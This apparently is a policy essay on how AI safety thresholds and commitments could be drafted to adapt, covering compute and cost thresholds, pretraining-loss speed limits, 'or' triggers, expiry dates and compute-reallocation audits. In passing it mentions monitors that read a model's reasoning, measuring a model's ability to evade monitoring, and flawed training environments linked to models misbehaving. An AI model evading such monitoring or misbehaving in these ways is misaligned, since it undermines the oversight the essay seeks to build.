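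If the threshold had followed algorithmic efficiency, which doubled every 8.5 months, it would have fallen by a factor of 2^(36/8.5), or about 19, in three years. That would have put it at 5.3 × 10^24 in October 2026, low enough to cover many of the Claude models that fell below the real threshold. If it had followed the size of the largest training runs, which doubled every 7 months, it would have risen by a factor of 2^(36/7), or about 35, to 3.5 × 10^27, and might have covered nobody. Both trends come from the same report, but the resulting thresholds are more than 600 times apart.

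SB 1047's $100 million cost test would have had the same problem, because it would have risen slowly with inflation. CNAS estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. A test indexed to that decline would have dropped to about $100,000 over the same period.

Whoever calculates the index can also bias it, and the estimates are so uncertain that nobody could prove it. A drafter can limit the damage by capping the threshold's yearly change at, say, a factor of three in either direction. This keeps a bad estimate from abolishing the threshold overnight, though the threshold will sometimes lag behind the technology.

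The AI Diffusion Framework, the abandoned US export rule, used a different kind of moving threshold. It controlled exports of the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted models whose weights were already public, as well as closed models less powerful than the best public one. This makes sense for an export rule, because there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. Most of the rule never applied, so nobody knows how well the exemption would have worked.

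The exemption would be a poor template for a safety law. If one developer published the weights of a model that can help design a biological weapon, every company with a closed model of similar ability would lose its duty to screen for such requests, just when the danger had increased. The exemption can also only remove models from the rule, so it could not have extended the rule to the Anthropic models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

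### Letting an official change the number

A delegated update suits changes that nobody can reduce to a formula. EU lawmakers let the European Commission update the AI Act's compute threshold but set no deadline for doing so. They could have required the Commission to decide every August whether to change the threshold and to explain its decision. If it missed the date, the threshold would have moved to whatever the Act's panel of scientific experts had last recommended. The Commission would have had to decide in August 2025 and in August 2026, the month it began enforcing the rules. It might well have kept the threshold at 10^25, but companies would have known its reasons.

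The same power lets an official weaken a rule without a parliamentary vote. This worries people because France and Germany have already pushed for a higher threshold. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by letting the official tighten the rule quickly but requiring a longer consultation to loosen it.

How much to leave to officials is an old question in law. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), compared rules, which settle what the law requires before anyone acts, with standards, which leave a judge or official to settle it afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and "drive safely" is a standard. Rules cost more to write, because someone has to work out the details in advance. Standards cost more to apply, because someone has to work them out again in each case. If a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, and a standard costs S and s, the rule is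 cheaper once the number of uses n satisfies

n > (R − S)/(s − r)

For example, suppose a rule costs $10 million to write and $10,000 per use, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $100,000 per use. The rule becomes cheaper overall after 100 uses. Kumar and Manning forecast about 15 new models a year near the frontier, so an AI rule that goes out of date in two years would probably apply to only about 30. These costs are invented, but rules that expire quickly and cover few models are the hardest to justify.

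Kaplow's comparison fits AI well on cost but badly on timing. If a model helps kill thousands of people, it is too late for a court to decide what "reasonable testing" should have meant, so an official would have to apply the standard before release. Companies also struggle to plan around standards. The EU's requirement that high-risk systems be robust is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and the EU delayed it partly because nobody had yet made it more like a rule.

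### A charge instead of a limit

A government that is unsure of its numbers could also drop the limit and charge for the harmful activity, leaving companies to decide how much of it to do. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). If the government knows what it costs companies to cut back, a charge and a limit can achieve the same result. If it doesn't, the charge has an expected advantage of

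Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

as Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, sets out in lecture slides. C″ is the slope of marginal cost, meaning how much more each further unit of cutting back costs than the one before. B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because each further unit does less good than the one before. σ² is the variance of the government's error about marginal cost. When Δ is positive the charge is better, and when it is negative the limit is better.

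Suppose each further unit costs $2 million more than the last (C″ = 2) and brings $1 million less benefit (B″ = −1), and the government's estimate of marginal cost is typically off by $4 million (σ² = 16). Then Δ = 16 × 1/8 = 2, and the charge is better by $2 million on average. If each further unit instead brings $4 million less benefit than the last (B″ = −4), then Δ = 16 × (−2)/8 = −4, and the limit is better by $4 million on average.

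Under a charge, a $4 million mistake makes companies cut back two units too many or too few. This matters little if those two units do about as much good as any others, but a great deal if they make the difference between safety and disaster. The second case favours a limit, and many people think AI is closer to that case because a small gain in ability might let a model help a novice make a weapon.

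The formula holds only if errors about cost are unrelated to errors about benefit. Better training methods make each operation more useful to the company, so giving it up costs more, but they also make each operation more dangerous, so giving it up does more good. When the two errors move together, we must subtract their covariance divided by C″ from the charge's advantage. In the first example, a covariance of 8 would subtract $4 million, turning the charge's $2 million advantage into a $2 million disadvantage.

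Weitzman's model is still only a rough guide here. Nobody has measured these slopes for AI, and the formula approximates the cost and benefit curves near a single point, so it handles abrupt changes in them badly. The model also assumes that the government can measure the right thing. Anthropic's models that used fewer than 10^26 operations would have escaped most of a tax on operations, just as they escaped the limit.

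### Joining triggers with "or"

Because any one measure may stop working, a law can use several and apply when a developer meets any of them. Suppose it uses three tests, each of which misses 30 percent of dangerous models, and the misses are independent. The law then misses 2.7 percent of dangerous models (0.3³) if meeting one test is enough for it to apply, but 66 percent (1 − 0.7³) if a model must meet all three.

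Real tests tend to fail together. A small, efficient company might fall below a compute test, a cost test and a revenue test, so the "or" version would miss between 2.7 and 30 percent. The "or" version also catches more harmless models. If each test wrongly catches 10 percent of them, three unrelated tests joined by "or" catch 27 percent.

California's SB 53 joins its compute and revenue tests for large developers with "and". Suppose the law instead covered any company that passed the compute test or earned $500 million from general-purpose models it had trained itself. Anthropic could then have trained every model below 10^26 operations and still have had to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. (Legislators would also have had to change the definition of catastrophic risk, which depends on the compute test.)

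The weak point of this device is that it is easy to undo. In the example above, changing one "or" to "and" raises the share of dangerous models that the law misses from 2.7 to 66 percent, yet an amendment making that change looks like a technicality.

### A fixed minimum with discretion above it

Anthropic's promise to pause was all or nothing, and Anthropic dropped it when keeping it meant giving up too much. A safeguard can avoid this by setting a minimum that nobody may lower and leaving everything above it to judgement.

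Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out when this is the best possible arrangement. They studied a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. The person may also have real needs, such as a medical bill, which nobody else can verify. Locking away all the money would make it impossible to pay the bill, while locking away none would make it easy to describe a holiday as a need. The best commitment is a minimum level of saving, with complete freedom above it, if

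F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

never falls as θ rises, up to the point where the minimum starts to bind. Here θ is the size of the need, f(θ) is its probability density and F(θ) is the chance that the need is no larger than θ. β is the weight, below 1, that the tempted person puts on the future. In plain words, somewhat larger needs must not be drastically rarer than smaller ones.

Suppose the need is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 2, and β is 0.8. When tempted, the person spends as if the need were 1.25 times its real size (1/0.8). The best minimum starts to bind at a real need of 1.33, when the person wants to spend what a need of 1.67 would justify. Needs between 1.33 and 2 average 1.67, so the restriction is right on average for the cases it affects. It is too strict when the need is close to 2, but removing it would do more harm through overspending in the other cases.

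An AI company is in a similar position. It may have a good reason, which outsiders cannot verify, to relax a protection, such as what it knows about a competitor, but it also has a financial incentive to do so. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has had roughly the recommended form, with ASL-3 protections as the minimum and case-by-case judgement above them. If the company had started this way in 2023, it would still have had to build the classifiers that were the policy's main success, and its staff would have been under less pressure to conclude that a model was below a threshold.

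The theory fits AI less well in two respects. First, the minimum works only if the person who might be tempted cannot change it, and Anthropic can change its own. Second, the drafter must know roughly what needs could arise, but in most of the earlier cases the drafters were wrong about that. In practice, a company may also treat the minimum as all that anyone expects of it.

### Expiry dates and outside consent

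An expiry date forces somebody to review a safeguard. The White House commitments of July 2023 had none. If they had been set to expire after two years unless renewed, each company would have had to say publicly in July 2025 whether it would continue, and journalists would have asked what it had done so far.

But the renewal would have come six months into the Trump administration, and some companies might have let their promises lapse. Without an expiry date, the promises formally continued. An expiry date helps whoever benefits from doing nothing, so the drafter should choose what happens if nobody acts. For instance, the commitments could have required any company that neither renewed nor withdrew by the deadline to pay for an outside audit.

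Requiring an outside body to approve changes guards against a company weakening a rule for its own benefit. In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that left out its promise to stop competing with a leading rival and assist it, and didn't explain why. If OpenAI had needed an independent trustee's approval to withdraw the promise, it would have had to justify the change, and it had a good argument because no project was clearly ahead. The trustee could have agreed on condition that OpenAI replaced the promise with one that suited several near-equal companies, such as a promise to pause if a stated number of the others did.

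The effect of this veto depends heavily on who holds it. Microsoft could block changes to its AGI clause with OpenAI, and it used that power to get better commercial terms. A body without a financial interest would be less likely to do so, but it might block useful changes out of caution or because it doesn't understand the technology. If its consent were required only to loosen a rule, a company could at least tighten the rule immediately.

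### A limit based on pretraining loss

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes this to mean influencing when developers build AI above a given level of capability. Any such plan needs a measure of capability, and in November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed one.

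Pachocki's measure is pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token of unseen text. Perplexity, the term in the title of Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), expresses the same quantity on another scale. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as it would be between two equally likely tokens, which is a loss of 0.69 with natural logarithms. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76.

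Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would not cross the first common limit until they had, for example, a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning.

This design avoids two of the forecasts that undermined earlier safeguards. Developers don't need to predict when a model will reach the limit. At the speed Cotra and colleagues measured for 2022 to early 2026, OpenAI's loss would have taken nearly three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70, but at the speed since then it would take less than five months. A limit on loss would apply at the right point at either speed. Developers also don't need to predict how efficient pre-training will become, because better methods lower the loss even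 if compute stays the same.

But a limit on loss also depends on the premise that capability comes mainly from pre-training. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic challenged that premise in December with the figures below, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates. The capability scores come from an internal Anthropic index that appears to be a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale.

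| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |

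A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, probably because OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, so comparing them helps separate the effect of later training from that of pre-training. Reinforcement learning and other later work added 15.5 points to GPT-4o, while the better pre-training of GPT-4.5 added only 10.

OpenAI's own record supports this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though the models became far more capable. If developers in 2023 had adopted a limit slightly below GPT-4.5's loss, they could have built nearly all the reasoning models of the next two years without reaching it. Loss may track capability better now, because OpenAI's pre-training has improved quickly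 since GPT-5.3, a period Kaplan's table doesn't cover. But the limit was supposed to work during every period of progress.

### How developers could get around it

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z would be useful for almost everything, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to some of the tokens that occur there. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might have more trouble with a company that changed its training objective for a good reason and happened to raise the loss.

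The numbers are also hard to compare even when companies report them honestly. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, for a total of 1,040, and another splits it into 1,700 tokens with an average loss of 0.65, for a total of 1,105. The second model has a lower loss per token but predicts the passage less well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, but Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily create a shared test.

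*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, so even perfectly comparable losses are not a reliable measure of accuracy. Suppose one model gives the right answer to every yes-or-no question a probability of 60 percent. It is always right, and its loss is 0.51. A second model gives the right answer a probability of 99 percent on nine questions out of ten and 40 percent on the tenth. It is wrong a tenth of the time, but its loss is only 0.10. This matters less for the safety proposal than the omission of reinforcement learning does, since developers would be comparing models over huge amounts of text.

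Kaplan's third and most serious objection is that developers who may not improve pre-training will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers potentially more dangerous. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A limit on loss could therefore push companies towards training that is more likely to make models misbehave.

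A limit can also hold back progress that then arrives all at once when the limit ends. Larsen and colleagues note that companies would keep discovering better methods during the limit, even if they could not use them. If methods improved sixfold a year and the limit ended after one year, a company could use the full sixfold improvement in its next training run. They don't think this defeats the proposal, because the delay has value in itself and developers could lift the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues would support the proposal even as it stands, if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

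### Redrafting the proposal

Pachocki asked for limits based on loss "and other measurements", so his position is closer to Kaplan's than it seems from the argument over loss. Kaplan wants developers to track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A limit that applied when any one of these measures, including loss, crossed its threshold would close most of the gap in the table. For example, a limit that applied at a loss below 0.88 or a capability score of at least 140 would have stopped GPT-4.5, o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Loss would still be useful because developers know it before the later stages of training begin, while they can measure the capability score only once the model is finished.

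The milestone needs to be defined as carefully as the limit. If the rule only requires developers to "understand and monitor" AI well enough, a company that has reached the limit will want to believe it has succeeded, and its rivals will disagree, as Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed about AGI. It would help to write the test for a new monitor in advance and let someone else run it. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by Altman and Brockman names an outside verifier, while Kaplan's post raises the possibility of evaluators working inside the laboratories.

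The agreement should also state the assumption that loss and capability will keep moving together, and require the parties to check it every few months. If another model like o1 gains 15 points with no change in loss, the parties would learn this from their own check and have to revise the limit.

### Duties on companies instead of models

The problems with loss and compute come from trying to decide which models are dangerous. A law can avoid some of them by placing duties on companies that do a lot of advanced AI work, regardless of their models' properties. The law would then cover even models that nobody outside the company has seen. Anthropic's published loss curve includes three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, the last well ahead of the company's best released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

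The most detailed recent proposal is Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). It would slow AI development by limiting how much of its computing power a company uses to make AI more capable. Each company would log every job its chips run, including who started it, which model it involved and how many chip-hours it used. It would sort the jobs into categories, publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describe a random sample of about 30 projects that it had not classed as capabilities research. An outside auditor would check the result.

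In Dean and Larsen's illustration, an unrestricted company uses 66 percent of its compute for capabilities, while a restricted one uses 20 percent for capabilities and 51 percent to serve customers. They think a thorough audit could keep the error to about 6 percent, even if the company tried to cheat. The most likely ways to cheat would be to rent chips elsewhere or to describe capabilities research as something else. Much research is both capabilities research and something else, since a method that makes a model follow instructions better may also make it more useful. Dean and Larsen would count such work as capabilities research.

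A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research does not depend on loss, a compute threshold or any test of a model, but it does depend on an assumption about how fast companies grow. If a company cut that share from 66 percent to 20 percent, it would be doing as much capabilities research as before once its total compute had grown 3.3-fold. OpenAI's capacity grew about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate it would reach that point in little more than a year, though it would still be doing less than without the limit. OpenAI's computing pledge had the opposite flaw, because it was a share of a fixed amount, which becomes a smaller part of the total as the company grows. For a restriction on capabilities research, a fixed amount is safer.

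Duties on companies would have prevented the most obvious failure of SB 53, since Anthropic would have stayed covered however much compute it used. They would not help with companies too small to qualify. If the cost of a given capability falls a thousandfold in five years, as CNAS estimated, firms that no such law covers will eventually be able to train a model that only the richest laboratories can train today. The law would still need a model-based trigger, joined by "or", to cover those firms.

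### Whether flexibility invites weakening

The strongest reason to distrust these devices is that companies have so far used whatever freedom they had to loosen the safeguards they controlled. A rigid promise is at least easy to understand, and breaking it embarrasses the company somewhat. If a promise allows for revision, the company can weaken it a little each year without ever breaking it.

However, rigid promises do not always survive to do any good. Suppose a rigid safeguard provides protection worth R while it lasts, and there is a chance q that its premise fails and the company abandons it. A flexible one provides F either way. The flexible safeguard is better if

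F > (1 − q)R

With R at 10 and q at 60 percent, the rigid safeguard is worth 4 on average, so a flexible one worth 6 is better. But if the company then weakens the flexible one to 3, the rigid one would have been the better choice. The objection is therefore right about badly designed flexibility, though its strength depends on how likely the premise is to fail. The earlier cases suggest that drafters should not assume q is small.

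Safeguards should be easy to tighten and slow to loosen. If Anthropic could loosen its policy only after 90 days' public notice, and only for models it had not yet started to train, critics could respond before the change took effect, and the company could not loosen the policy to let through a model that had just failed a test. The company could still correct a real mistake in the policy after three months. That may be too long in an emergency, so an outside body might have the power to shorten the wait.

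A company can write these devices into its own policy, but it can also delete them, so they work best in law or in contracts that someone else can enforce. Anthropic has come to a similar view of disclosure. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the company supported state laws requiring developers to publish their safety practices, but argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments must do more.
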